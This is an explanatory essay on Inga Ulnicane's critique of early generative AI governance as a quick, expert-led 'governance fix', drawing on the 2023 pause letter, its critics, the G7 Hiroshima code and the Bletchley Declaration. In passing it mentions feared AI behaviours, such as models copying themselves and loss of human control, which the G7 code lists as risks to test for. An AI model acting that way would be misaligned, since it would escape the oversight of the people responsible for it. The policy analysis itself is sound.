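# Inga Ulnicane on the politics of governing generative AI after ChatGPT

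## Ulnicane and the dispute over AI after ChatGPT

Inga Ulnicane is a policy scholar who studies how governments and international organisations deal with new technologies. Her main claim about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is that the first international efforts to govern it turned a political question into a task for experts. She argues that officials asked how to manage the technology's risks but largely did not ask what it is for or who should have a say in that.

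Ulnicane (2024) made the argument in *Governance fix?*, an article that appeared online in July 2024, when she worked at the University of Birmingham. *Governance fix?* examines the work of the G7 group of rich democracies, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. She uses "governance fix" to mean governance that experts design quickly and without public debate about goals.

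Ulnicane is now an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Her work combines policy analysis, political science and the social study of science and technology, according to *Dr Inga Ulnicane*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). In the Human Brain Project, a very large EU-funded research collaboration, she chaired the working group on dual use, meaning research that can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents on AI in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* to see how their writers presented governance as a way to resolve public controversy. Her later conference papers, including *The roles of government and power asymmetries*, examine what governments do, and could do, when a few companies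 hold most of the power.

### From the pause letter to the summit

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any app before it, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to pause. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the computer scientists Yoshua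 Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Elon Musk.

The signatories asked whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda, whether to automate even fulfilling jobs, and whether to build minds that might one day replace human beings. "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," they wrote. Yet their plan gave most of the work to specialists and left no decisions to ordinary citizens. Laboratories and independent experts would write safety protocols together during the pause, and outside experts would audit them. Developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules, a certification system and a way of tracking large stocks of computing power.

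The opening sentence of the letter carried a footnote to several works, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted the statement at length. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. They wrote that attention should go instead to the exploitative conduct of the companies, which were "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities". They wanted regulators to act,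 and in its summary they listed the right aims of regulation as transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, also complained that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

The Future of Life Institute answered this kind of criticism on the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute's staff listed discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power among the harms that AI already causes, and noted their support for the EU's AI Act. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," they wrote. This is hard to dispute logically, and some of the letter's measures, such as liability and auditing, would also affect current systems. But the critics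 objected to the letter's priorities. The institute said the pause would not affect any system already on the market, so the letter's main demand offered nothing to people whom those systems had already harmed.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google at the start of May. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) describes both his near-term and more distant fears: fake images and text that leave people unable to tell what is true, job losses, and machines that become more intelligent than humans. He had once thought such machines were thirty to fifty years away, or further.

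Hinton rejected the pause as "utterly unrealistic". In an interview reported by Daniel (2023) in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, he argued that China would not stop if the United States did, and he wanted development to continue with comparable resources for safety. This is in tension with what he had told the *New York Times* only days before, that scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it. His view of who should decide was also mixed. "The tech leaders have the best understanding of it," he told Reuters, but he added that politicians had to take part and that everyone had to think about it. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he favoured global regulation but doubted that it would work, and he thought scientists were more likely than regulators to come up with good safeguards.

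On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for experts and executives to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no demands and assigns no tasks. Its sponsors wanted to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said more definitely who should act. He wanted the industry and governments to address these risks through the sort of cooperation that has so far prevented nuclear war,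 while also dealing with misuse and misinformation.

Bender thought the whole exercise was a diversion. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted her comparison with the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, in which the monster always turns out to be a man in a mask. Bender argued that the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at their data theft and energy use. Goudarzi herself asked why people with such grave fears about a technology kept releasing and improving it.

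The editors of *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, answered them in August with *Big bang, low bar* (2023). The title sums up the principle that the greater the potential damage, the less it should take for people to treat a danger as serious. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk of extinction because it seems remote, but it does not settle how much attention extinction should get at the expense of discrimination or fraud, or who should decide.

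In the autumn, civil society groups wrote their own letter, which centred on that last matter. Two days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes the letter at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

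They called the summit a "closed door event" that involved too much speculation about "frontier" systems, the most capable models of the day, whose makers now sought to shape the rules. They were concerned about more ordinary harms, such as workers being fired by an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces relying on discredited predictions. They argued that work on present dangers would lay the foundations for managing future ones, which they did not dismiss. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

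### One footnote, two frames

Ulnicane analyzes such disputes in terms of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some problems, causes and remedies stand out and others are overlooked. Policy scholars use the concept to explain why some controversies persist despite new evidence. In their account, the parties agree on many of the facts but disagree about which ones matter.

In a footnote, the pause letter's signatories cited *Stochastic Parrots* to support the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. They used the paper as evidence that powerful machines may escape control, a danger they blamed on a race between laboratories and wanted to address by halting that race. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors saw it as evidence of harm that companies were already doing because of the way they operate, and they wanted those companies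 regulated. The two camps could agree on every finding in the paper and still disagree about the problem, its cause and its remedy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that citing someone means claiming their support only for that one sentence. But the four objected to phrases in that sentence, including "human-competitive intelligence".

Mitchell described the letter almost as a framing scholar would, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it "asserts a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that suited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor, with about €3.5 million in 2021. Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The danger a frame describes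 may be real even if the frame suits its backers, so Mitchell's remark is a reason to examine the letter's priorities more closely, but not yet to reject them.

### Existential against immediate risks

Shortly before the summit, Ulnicane quoted the civil society letter in an October 2023 blog post, *Politics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*. She saw the letter as part of a wider problem, in which a few large companies hold much of the power over AI and civil society has few opportunities to take part. "Who is included in and who is excluded from decision-making?" she asked, along with what role government should play and how different social groups share power. She thought more expertise and evidence would not settle these questions, because they call for open debate between people with different interests and values.

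In her own summary of the 2024 article *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane wrote that the early governance initiatives framed the public debate "largely in terms of existential vs immediate risks". Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Immediate risks are harms that are already occurring or close at hand, such as discrimination, disinformation and breach of copyright. Ulnicane does not take a side. She objects that both are risks, so anyone who accepts the choice has already accepted that governing AI means reducing harm. People can then debate governance without asking what goals the technology should serve, who should choose them, or whether the public wanted it in the first place. Ulnicane doubts that the public did, and regards generative AI as largely a push from its suppliers, with "unclear public demand".

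This reading fits some of the 2023 texts much better than others. It fits the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which addresses only one risk. The pause letter is a harder case. Its signatories asked what people want from AI and refused to leave the answer to executives, but they handed the details to experts and hoped to "give society a chance to adapt", which is close to the passive role for society that Ulnicane criticises in the official initiatives. The civil society letter does not fit at all. Its signatories demanded a share in decisions, and Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data wanted policy that would steer AI "in a democratic and socially useful direction", which is a statement about purpose. Ulnicane's point still holds in a narrower form. If a government treats such critics as concerned only with immediate risks, it can add bias and disinformation to the summit's agenda and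 consider their concerns answered without giving them any part in decisions.

Some people's views also don't fit the contrast. Hinton feared fake images as well as a machine takeover. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters, in remarks that Fox Business repeated, that AI would not need to match human intelligence to pose that danger.

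Ulnicane's article cites the pause letter, the reply to it, the extinction statement and the civil society letter, all of which appear in the reference list printed with its Russian translation, *Решение проблем управления* (2025). These texts are background to her study, and her comments on them are interpretation. She set out to examine documents from the G7, the OECD and the summit, and she finds that in these official initiatives risk management crowds out purpose and the public has only a minor role. That finding does not depend on whether she interprets the letter-writers correctly.

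## The argument that governance became a quick expert fix

Ulnicane adapted "governance fix" from "technological fix", which Alvin Weinberg coined in the 1960s for inventions that help solve social problems. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the American government's nuclear research centres, and he wanted the government to use its laboratories to work on problems such as poverty and water shortages.

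Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that solving a social problem means persuading a great many people to behave differently, which is slow and often fails, whereas solving an engineering problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, he wrote that it was relatively simple to mobilise the Manhattan Project once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore asked whether a device could remove a social problem, or at least make it easier to handle, without changing people's attitudes.

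Weinberg used water as one example. Southern California and other dry places had usually dealt with shortages by taking water from someone else. Social engineers, as he called people who try to change behaviour through law, education and moral persuasion, wanted residents to use less water or stay in the wetter Midwest. Weinberg proposed desalinating seawater with nuclear power, which would not take water from anyone else. He expected huge plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He wrote that technologists also asked what right an expert had to deny people green lawns and swimming pools if there was another way to supply the water.

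A technological fix is attractive partly because it gives people what they already want. But it also leaves those wants unquestioned, so nobody has to discuss whether a dry region should have so many lawns.

Weinberg stated the main objections himself. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He thought the hydrogen bomb had produced this kind of peace, because it deterred large wars but left the gap between rich and poor nations as a cause of future ones. He agreed with the social engineers that technological fixes do not get to the heart of a problem, but he defended the fixes on the grounds that they buy time.

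*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) collected the arguments of later critics, who paid more attention to politics. The philosopher Alan Drengson argued that short-term fixes could hide the sources of larger problems. Another philosopher, Arne Naess, thought that such fixes favoured the status quo because their supporters judged what was reasonable by current ways of life. Johnston worried that people who accept a fix may not notice how its promoters have framed the problem. Weinberg had mixed feelings about public participation, and observed that nuclear energy "seems to do best where the underlying political structure is elitist".

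### From devices to rules

Ulnicane describes a governance fix as quick, technocratic and instrumental, and as lacking public debate about goals. In such a fix, experts treat governance as a technical task and use it to deal with the problems a technology brings. She notes that technological fixes let companies promote their own interests and let policymakers avoid searching for more complex answers. A governance fix could plausibly do the same.

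The analogy is inexact because Weinberg counted legal measures among the social engineer's main tools, so he would have classed AI regulation as social engineering. A rule for AI developers also works only if they change their behaviour, which a technological fix is supposed to make unnecessary. The similarity is that people could propose desalination without questioning the lawns, and they can write a safety code for AI models without asking whether people need the models and for what. The old criticisms therefore do not automatically apply to every code or standard. A critic still has to show that a particular code is incomplete or misses the cause of a problem. For example, if the cause is that a few companies hold most of the power, tests for dangerous outputs will not remove it, and expensive tests could protect those companies from smaller rivals.

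Ulnicane calls the result the "paradox of generative AI governance": the public uses the technology widely, while a narrow circle of experts governs it. Wide use alone does not make this a paradox, since millions of people fly and take medicines, and most are content to leave the rules to specialists. People can choose whether to open ChatGPT, but that choice gives them no say in how its maker obtained the training data, or whether an employer will use a similar system to sort job applications. In *(Un)stable diffusions*, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reason for expecting wider governance, calling generative AI "a uniquely public technology" because it depends on public data and participation. People who supplied the material for the technology have a claim on it that airline passengers do not have on aircraft.

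In a July 2024 conference paper, Ulnicane discussed policymakers' repeated claim that they must get AI governance right to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The claim doesn't specify what the benefits are or who gets them, though hardly anyone could object to it. If a company replaces half its call centre staff with a chatbot, its owners may gain while its former employees lose. A government that looks only at the total can record a benefit without anyone discussing whether the exchange was fair.

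Ulnicane attributes the popularity of such language to the distribution of power. She argues that a few large companies have influence over politics and public debate, as well as money and technical skill, and that this makes deeply political questions look technical. Another explanation is that officials from countries with conflicting aims need wording they can all sign, and few would object to a promise of more benefits and fewer risks. Both explanations may be true. Ulnicane planned to use documents from civil society groups and consultancies as well as governments and international organisations, which should help to distinguish between them. If groups that oppose the companies use the same wording, corporate power is a less convincing explanation.

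### Responsible Innovation and polycentric governance

Ulnicane takes her alternative partly from Responsible Innovation, an approach researchers and practitioners have used for more than ten years. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), describing it as taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation. Their framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking early about what an innovation might lead to. Reflexivity means researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions, and inclusion means they bring the public and other groups into the discussion. Responsiveness means they change course when what they learn calls for it.

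Ulnicane uses three features of the wider approach. First, responsibility is collective, so society steers technology towards socially beneficial goals rather than leaving this to the conscience of individual developers. Second, public consultation goes both ways, so citizens help to shape a technology as well as hear about it. Third, governance covers the purpose and direction of innovation as well as its risks.

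Ulnicane's argument depends most on attention to purpose. Without it, even a highly inclusive process could be a governance fix. A government could invite a thousand citizens to rank the dangers of a product without ever asking whether they wanted it.

Responsible Innovation has had trouble with this too. According to *Governing beyond the project*, a study of research funding, the way people set up science and technology projects holds back the approach's more transformative ambitions. In the study's example of food security, genome editing looks like a solution if people frame the problem as low crop yields, but changes to land ownership and seed licensing look more plausible if they frame it as one of farmers' control over production. A public panel attached to a genome-editing project would meet only after somebody had chosen how to frame the problem. AI may bring further difficulties,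 since Bylieva and Nordmann (2025) argue in *Ontolytic Effects of AI* that it breaks down established categories, such as authorship, and so disrupts the foundations of Responsible Innovation.

Ulnicane combines Responsible Innovation with polycentric governance, an idea about where people should make decisions. Scholars introduced it in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many small governments worked side by side and critics saw only chaos. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, quotes their definition, "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account, through competition, cooperation or shared ways of settling conflicts.

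Ostrom, a political scientist, had evidence that such systems could work well. She and her colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to citizens. She applied the lesson to climate change, arguing that cities, states and regions should act without waiting for a global treaty. People in a polycentric system can use local knowledge, try things out and learn from what others have tried.

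Formally independent centres can still have unequal power. A centre with more money or expertise can set terms that the others follow in practice, and the same actors can sit in several centres. Ulnicane finds that the early governance of generative AI was polycentric but that a few developed countries dominated it. For example, all the G7 countries also belong to the OECD. When largely the same governments meet in different forums, they bring little of the local knowledge and variety that Ostrom valued.

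Ostrom did not think small centres could solve everything. She wrote that larger units could help with "local tyrants", discrimination and people who refuse to contribute. Ulnicane gives government a similar role, though the powerful actors she has in mind are global technology companies. She wants governments to correct this imbalance of power by enabling wide public participation.

Ulnicane borrows the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's distinction between differences in degree and differences in kind. People usually argue about whether a government should do more or less, but she asks what kind of thing it does, such as regulating, managing risks, funding research, buying products or enabling the public to take part. Drawing on OECD documents, she argues in *Beyond the regulatory state?* that a state that mainly reduces risks, guarantees safety and observes can end up reinforcing the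 companies' power. But her proposal relies on governments to correct the imbalance, including those that she says helped to produce it, and they may have little reason to change.

### Generative AI in schools

An education ministry might have to decide whether schools should use generative AI. Weinberg had already suggested that cheap computers could improve elementary teaching "without having first to improve our elementary teachers".

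A ministry that took the governance-fix approach would give computer scientists, data protection lawyers and software companies three months to report on risks such as cheating, false answers, unsuitable content and leaks of pupils' data. It would then publish a list of approved products with age limits and filters, train teachers to use them and open a hotline for complaints. These steps could be useful. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, G7 leaders made similar commitments on children in 2026, including AI systems that suit the user's age, for example by adapting a chatbot's language. Such safeguards may protect children, but they do not settle whether chatbots should be teaching them.

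A ministry that followed Ulnicane's alternative would ask teachers, parents and pupils what they most wanted to improve before anyone chose a product. It would compare a chatbot tutor with other uses of the money, such as more teaching assistants. If teachers said that paperwork took up their evenings, the ministry might buy a tool for that and keep chatbots away from younger pupils. It would ask whether the gains would go to children without help at home or mostly to a company seeking future customers. Districts could try different rules and compare the results, which is the polycentric part of the alternative. The ministry could also use its buying power to write the public's conditions into the contract, and it would have to be willing to stop a trial that went badly.

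Both ministries might approve the same product with the same filters. But in the second case, the people affected would have helped decide what it was for and could have turned it down. They would also have waited longer for an answer, while many pupils were already using chatbots at home.

### Expertise, speed and capture

A governance fix can be hard to distinguish from ordinary expert regulation, which is also technical and often leaves the public out. Leaving the public out is sometimes harmless because nobody disputes the goal. Johnston recounts a favourite story of Howard Scott, an early advocate of government by engineers, about passengers who fell from the crowded running boards of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop the falls, so engineers built cars without the boards.

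Ulnicane's own definition partly answers this objection. A governance fix leaves out deliberation about goals, so expert work towards a goal that people already share need not be one. But technical work often involves choices about goals. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) explains that harms such as human rights violations are hard to quantify, so the ranking of AI risks depends heavily on interpretation. Technology companies and specialised auditors carry out most of the assessments, and they largely ignore public input. An assessor who scores a small chance of disaster above a frequent injustice to welfare claimants has made a political choice.

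The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. Together, these works suggest that it is better to ask whether experts are choosing between different people's interests, and who authorised them to do so, than to look for speed or technical language. This test goes beyond Ulnicane's definition, and it is still hard to apply to the G7, whose leaders are elected and can authorise experts. Her demand for two-way consultation implies that an election every few years is not enough, but her definition gives no rule for when a parliament's approval would be enough.

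A more practical objection concerns speed, since the public took up ChatGPT in less time than many governments need to organise a citizens' panel. Ulnicane treats quick expert design as part of the problem, so the more detailed replies come from other writers. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) proposes replacing rigid, one-off rules with governance that adapts as the technology changes. It also lists risks of this approach, including weak oversight and regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators. Frequent revision could suit companies because they can afford to send lobbyists to every round.

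*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes matching participation to risk. Low-risk uses would need only public comments and hearings, medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops, and affected groups would share formal authority over high-risk uses, including a veto. This would save time on minor decisions. But somebody has to classify the risks first, which again gives experts the first decision, and the slowest procedure would apply where delay might be most dangerous. The proposal also bases how much say people get on risk, while Ulnicane wants the public to discuss purpose as well.

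A better reply is that what people want from AI changes more slowly than the models do. Parents can discuss what they want from schools without knowing what next year's chatbots will do, and officials can use their answers through several generations of products. Even if extreme risks require a fast, specialised forum, most decisions about AI in schools, hospitals or welfare offices do not.

Companies can also capture the consultation. In their 2021 study of AI policy documents, Ulnicane, Knight and their co-authors found high hopes for public engagement, but wrote that the documents were not specific about capture by vested interests or the difficulty of reaching consensus. *AI under great uncertainty* notes that almost half the members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI came from industry. In Canada, critics complained in 2023 that federal consultations on AI rules were heavily skewed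 towards business, according to a newspaper report cited in *AI policymaking as drama*.

Consultation can be broader than this. The EU received more than 400 responses to its consultation on the AI Act from civil society organisations, academic institutions and affected communities, according to *AI Literacy* (2026), although the same paper calls such participation marginal relative to the scale of AI deployment. It is also unclear from the number of responses whether they changed anything. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), which uses Ulnicane's term, also warns of a technocracy that rests on seemingly neutral experiments. Officials may learn a great deal about people by studying how they behave with chatbots, without giving them any say in governance.

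Ulnicane responds to the risk of capture by pointing to the special role of government, which can bring in groups that would otherwise lack influence. This helps only if the government is willing to limit the companies' part in the process. A ministry could cap the number of industry seats, pay citizens for their time and publish its reasons for rejecting any of the citizens' proposals. Companies could still find ways around such rules, but closed expert processes can be captured too, and outsiders are less likely to notice. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly concludes from the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and polygraph tests that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust.

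## What the study of G7, OECD and summit documents found

Ulnicane's 2024 article is a qualitative study of policy documents from the first international initiatives on generative AI. Ulnicane drew on research about framing, an approach that goes back to the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön, to examine how officials described the problem and its remedies, and what roles they gave to governments, companies and the public. In their 2021 study of earlier AI documents, Ulnicane and colleagues also followed the policy scholar Carol Bacchi in looking for silences, which are issues that writers leave out of the discussion by the way they state the problem.

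Showing that a short document neglects a topic is harder than showing what it says, because short documents leave out most things. Judging an omission requires a standard for what should have been included. Ulnicane took hers from Responsible Innovation, so her finding that officials neglected purpose means that they did less than this approach calls for, though they may still have done what they set out to do.

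The reference list in the Russian translation shows which official texts she used. Four come from the G7: the leaders' communiqué of 20 May 2023, and a statement, guiding principles and a code of conduct, all three dated 30 October. Three are OECD reports from 2023, one on language models and two on generative AI. The British texts are a discussion paper on frontier AI, an introduction to the summit and the Bletchley Declaration, which the participating countries issued there. She also cites speeches by Rishi Sunak, the American vice-president Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. These dozen or so texts span seven months, so her findings cover only the start of international policy on generative AI.

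### Overlapping forums with many of the same members

The texts clearly show how the forums that Ulnicane described as polycentric, but dominated by a few developed countries, worked together. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the Hiroshima process, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. In September the G7's digital ministers endorsed an OECD report on the technology's risks, challenges and opportunities, which used priorities from the leaders' communiqué. The ministers then presented the report to the leaders. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code, and said they looked forward to the British summit two days later.

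The whole process took a little over five months. According to the European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, the officials behind these initiatives emphasised that frontier AI was bringing humankind to a historic turning point. People who believe this will naturally want to act quickly.

Membership of the summit was wider than Ulnicane's finding might suggest. The EU and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. None of these seven countries is listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session on the second day. It lists the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. This smaller,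 richer group's discussion of testing with the developers supports Ulnicane's point about dominance better than the declaration, in which the broader group agreed on general aims.

### A list of risks

The Hiroshima process started mostly from the immediate risks that critics of the pause letter wanted governments to deal with, not from fears of extinction. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted the topics that the leaders suggested in May: governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use.

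By October the officials had a longer list, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, with eleven principles for developers to apply "commensurate to the risks". Under these principles, developers should test their systems before and after release, fix weaknesses, report what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. Other principles cover research on reducing risk, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.

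The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands on each principle. It lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they test a system, including help with making chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, discrimination, and disinformation or other threats to democratic values.

The code lists self-copying models and discrimination together, and developers are meant to handle both in much the same way, by testing for the risk and reducing it. This does not quite fit Ulnicane's remark that the early initiatives framed the debate as one between existential and immediate risks. But it supports her deeper point, because a developer can deal with discrimination as an item in a test plan without anyone asking whether an employer or a landlord should use the system at all.

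At Bletchley the governments ranked the risks more clearly. In the declaration, the UK government and the other participants noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important. They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, especially through cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control. Both parts of their agenda for further work concerned frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and develop policies based on those risks. They mentioned the wider effects on society only as context, and the agenda did not cover the risks they had noted in areas such as housing.

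One passage in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, fits Ulnicane's argument unusually well. The paper describes the overarching risk as "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", which would permanently deny people its benefits. The concern about trustworthiness is reasonable, since nobody gains from untrustworthy systems. But if losing the public's trust is itself a danger to manage, then people who decide they do not want the technology become part of the problem. Ulnicane would treat their view as an answer to the question of what the technology is for.

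Some of the evidence behind the paper was also closed to the public. The UK government had drawn partly on intelligence assessments, according to its press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, issued the week before the summit. Secrecy may be unavoidable where the subject is weapons or cyberattacks, but it makes it harder for outsiders to dispute the experts' judgement.

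One objection is that Ulnicane found an emphasis on risk because she read documents about risk. The British government called a summit on safety, and its discussion paper was openly focused on evidence for risks and explicitly not a statement of government policy, so it is unsurprising that few of its pages discuss purpose. The objection is weaker for the G7, whose leaders had asked for a review of opportunities as well as challenges.

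Ulnicane can also reply that governments chose to make AI the subject of these documents. She and her colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that governments could discuss AI in their health or climate policies, as one possible tool among several, instead of writing separate AI documents that start from the technology. This is a fair reply, but it means a reader would have to look at those policies before concluding that governments had generally neglected the purpose of AI. The 2024 study supports the narrower conclusion that they said little about it in these forums.

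### Purposes without a plan

Both groups of governments named purposes for AI. In their ninth principle, the G7 governments called on developers to prioritize systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", notably the climate crisis, global health and education. They linked this to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. In the code, they added that developers should work with civil society and community groups "to identify priority challenges" and find solutions.

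This principle is close to what Ulnicane asks for, because it concerns the direction of innovation and gives people outside the companies some part in choosing that direction. She wrote that officials "largely" neglected purpose, so one principle out of eleven does not refute her, but someone who had read only her summary would not expect it.

The code gives less detail on this principle than on the others, which better supports her argument. Under the principle on testing, there should be checks at several stages, covering specified risks, and developers should keep technical records. The principle on the world's greatest challenges doesn't indicate how much of a company's effort should go to them, or what should happen if community groups and the company disagree. A developer could build one tool for hospitals, sell everything else as before and say that it had followed the code. Its public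 reports might not reveal much either, because the code's examples of what to put in them include test results, limitations and risks to society, but not what the company has done for health or the climate.

The governments at Bletchley gave a longer list of good uses, including public services, food security, science, clean energy and biodiversity. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. But they did not rank these uses or compare AI with other ways of achieving the same goals.

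The G7 governments came closer to setting a direction when they said that developers should not build or release advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, seriously harm communities or facilitate terrorism. These limits on what the technology may become go beyond asking developers to make each product safer. They rule out harmful directions but don't help anyone choose among the rest.

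### The roles of companies and the public

The G7 texts leave most of the work to companies, which voluntarily assess the risks, choose the safeguards and publish the reports. Governments, meanwhile, prepare more lasting rules and consider ways to monitor the companies. Members of the public appear mainly as users, who can report faults, check whether a picture came from an AI system and take part in training that helps them benefit from the technology. These activities are useful, but they all come after somebody else has decided to build the system. Ulnicane criticises this as a "rather passive role" for society.

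The G7 leaders clearly did not see themselves as excluding outside voices. In their October statement, they called for "an inclusive governance for artificial intelligence". They instructed ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and business inside and outside the G7, including in developing countries, and promised to review the principles and the code through further consultation. Ulnicane's complaint still partly holds, because these are mostly consultations with organisations, and a parent or a call-centre worker has no obvious way to take part. The outside groups would also be commenting on texts whose basic approach the governments had already settled.

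The Bletchley Declaration contains a similar contrast. It states that "all actors have a role to play in ensuring the safety of AI" and lists nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia, but not the public. Elsewhere, the word "public" appears only in phrases about public trust, public services, the public sector and the public good. References to inclusion mostly mean cooperation among more countries.

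Yet *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, an annex to the British discussion paper for the summit, gives much the same list of who matters for safety but adds the public. It calls safety "a socio-technical challenge" that technical measures alone cannot solve. It also reports that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, although the evidence was insufficient to rule one out. This view is broader than a narrowly technocratic one, but it gives the public a role in safety and not in deciding what the technology is for. The annex was also not a statement of government policy.

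These texts are also poor evidence of how much say people have under national law. The G7 governments expected jurisdictions to apply the principles in their own ways, and the Bletchley participants wrote that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. In the same months, EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act, which would bind companies. A parliament could hold long public hearings on such a law, and a G7 code would not mention them. The texts also don't show whether companies changed what they did. To find that out, a researcher would have to look at what developers tested, released and withdrew.

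### Higher hopes in 2016–2018

Ulnicane and colleagues had reached rather different findings in a 2021 study, before ChatGPT was released. They collected 49 documents published from 2016 to 2018 in the EU and the United States and by international organisations from those regions. They chose free-standing documents in English that dealt with AI policy as a whole, and left out ethics guidelines and papers on single sectors such as health. Six team members marked the relevant passages using software and met regularly to compare their results.

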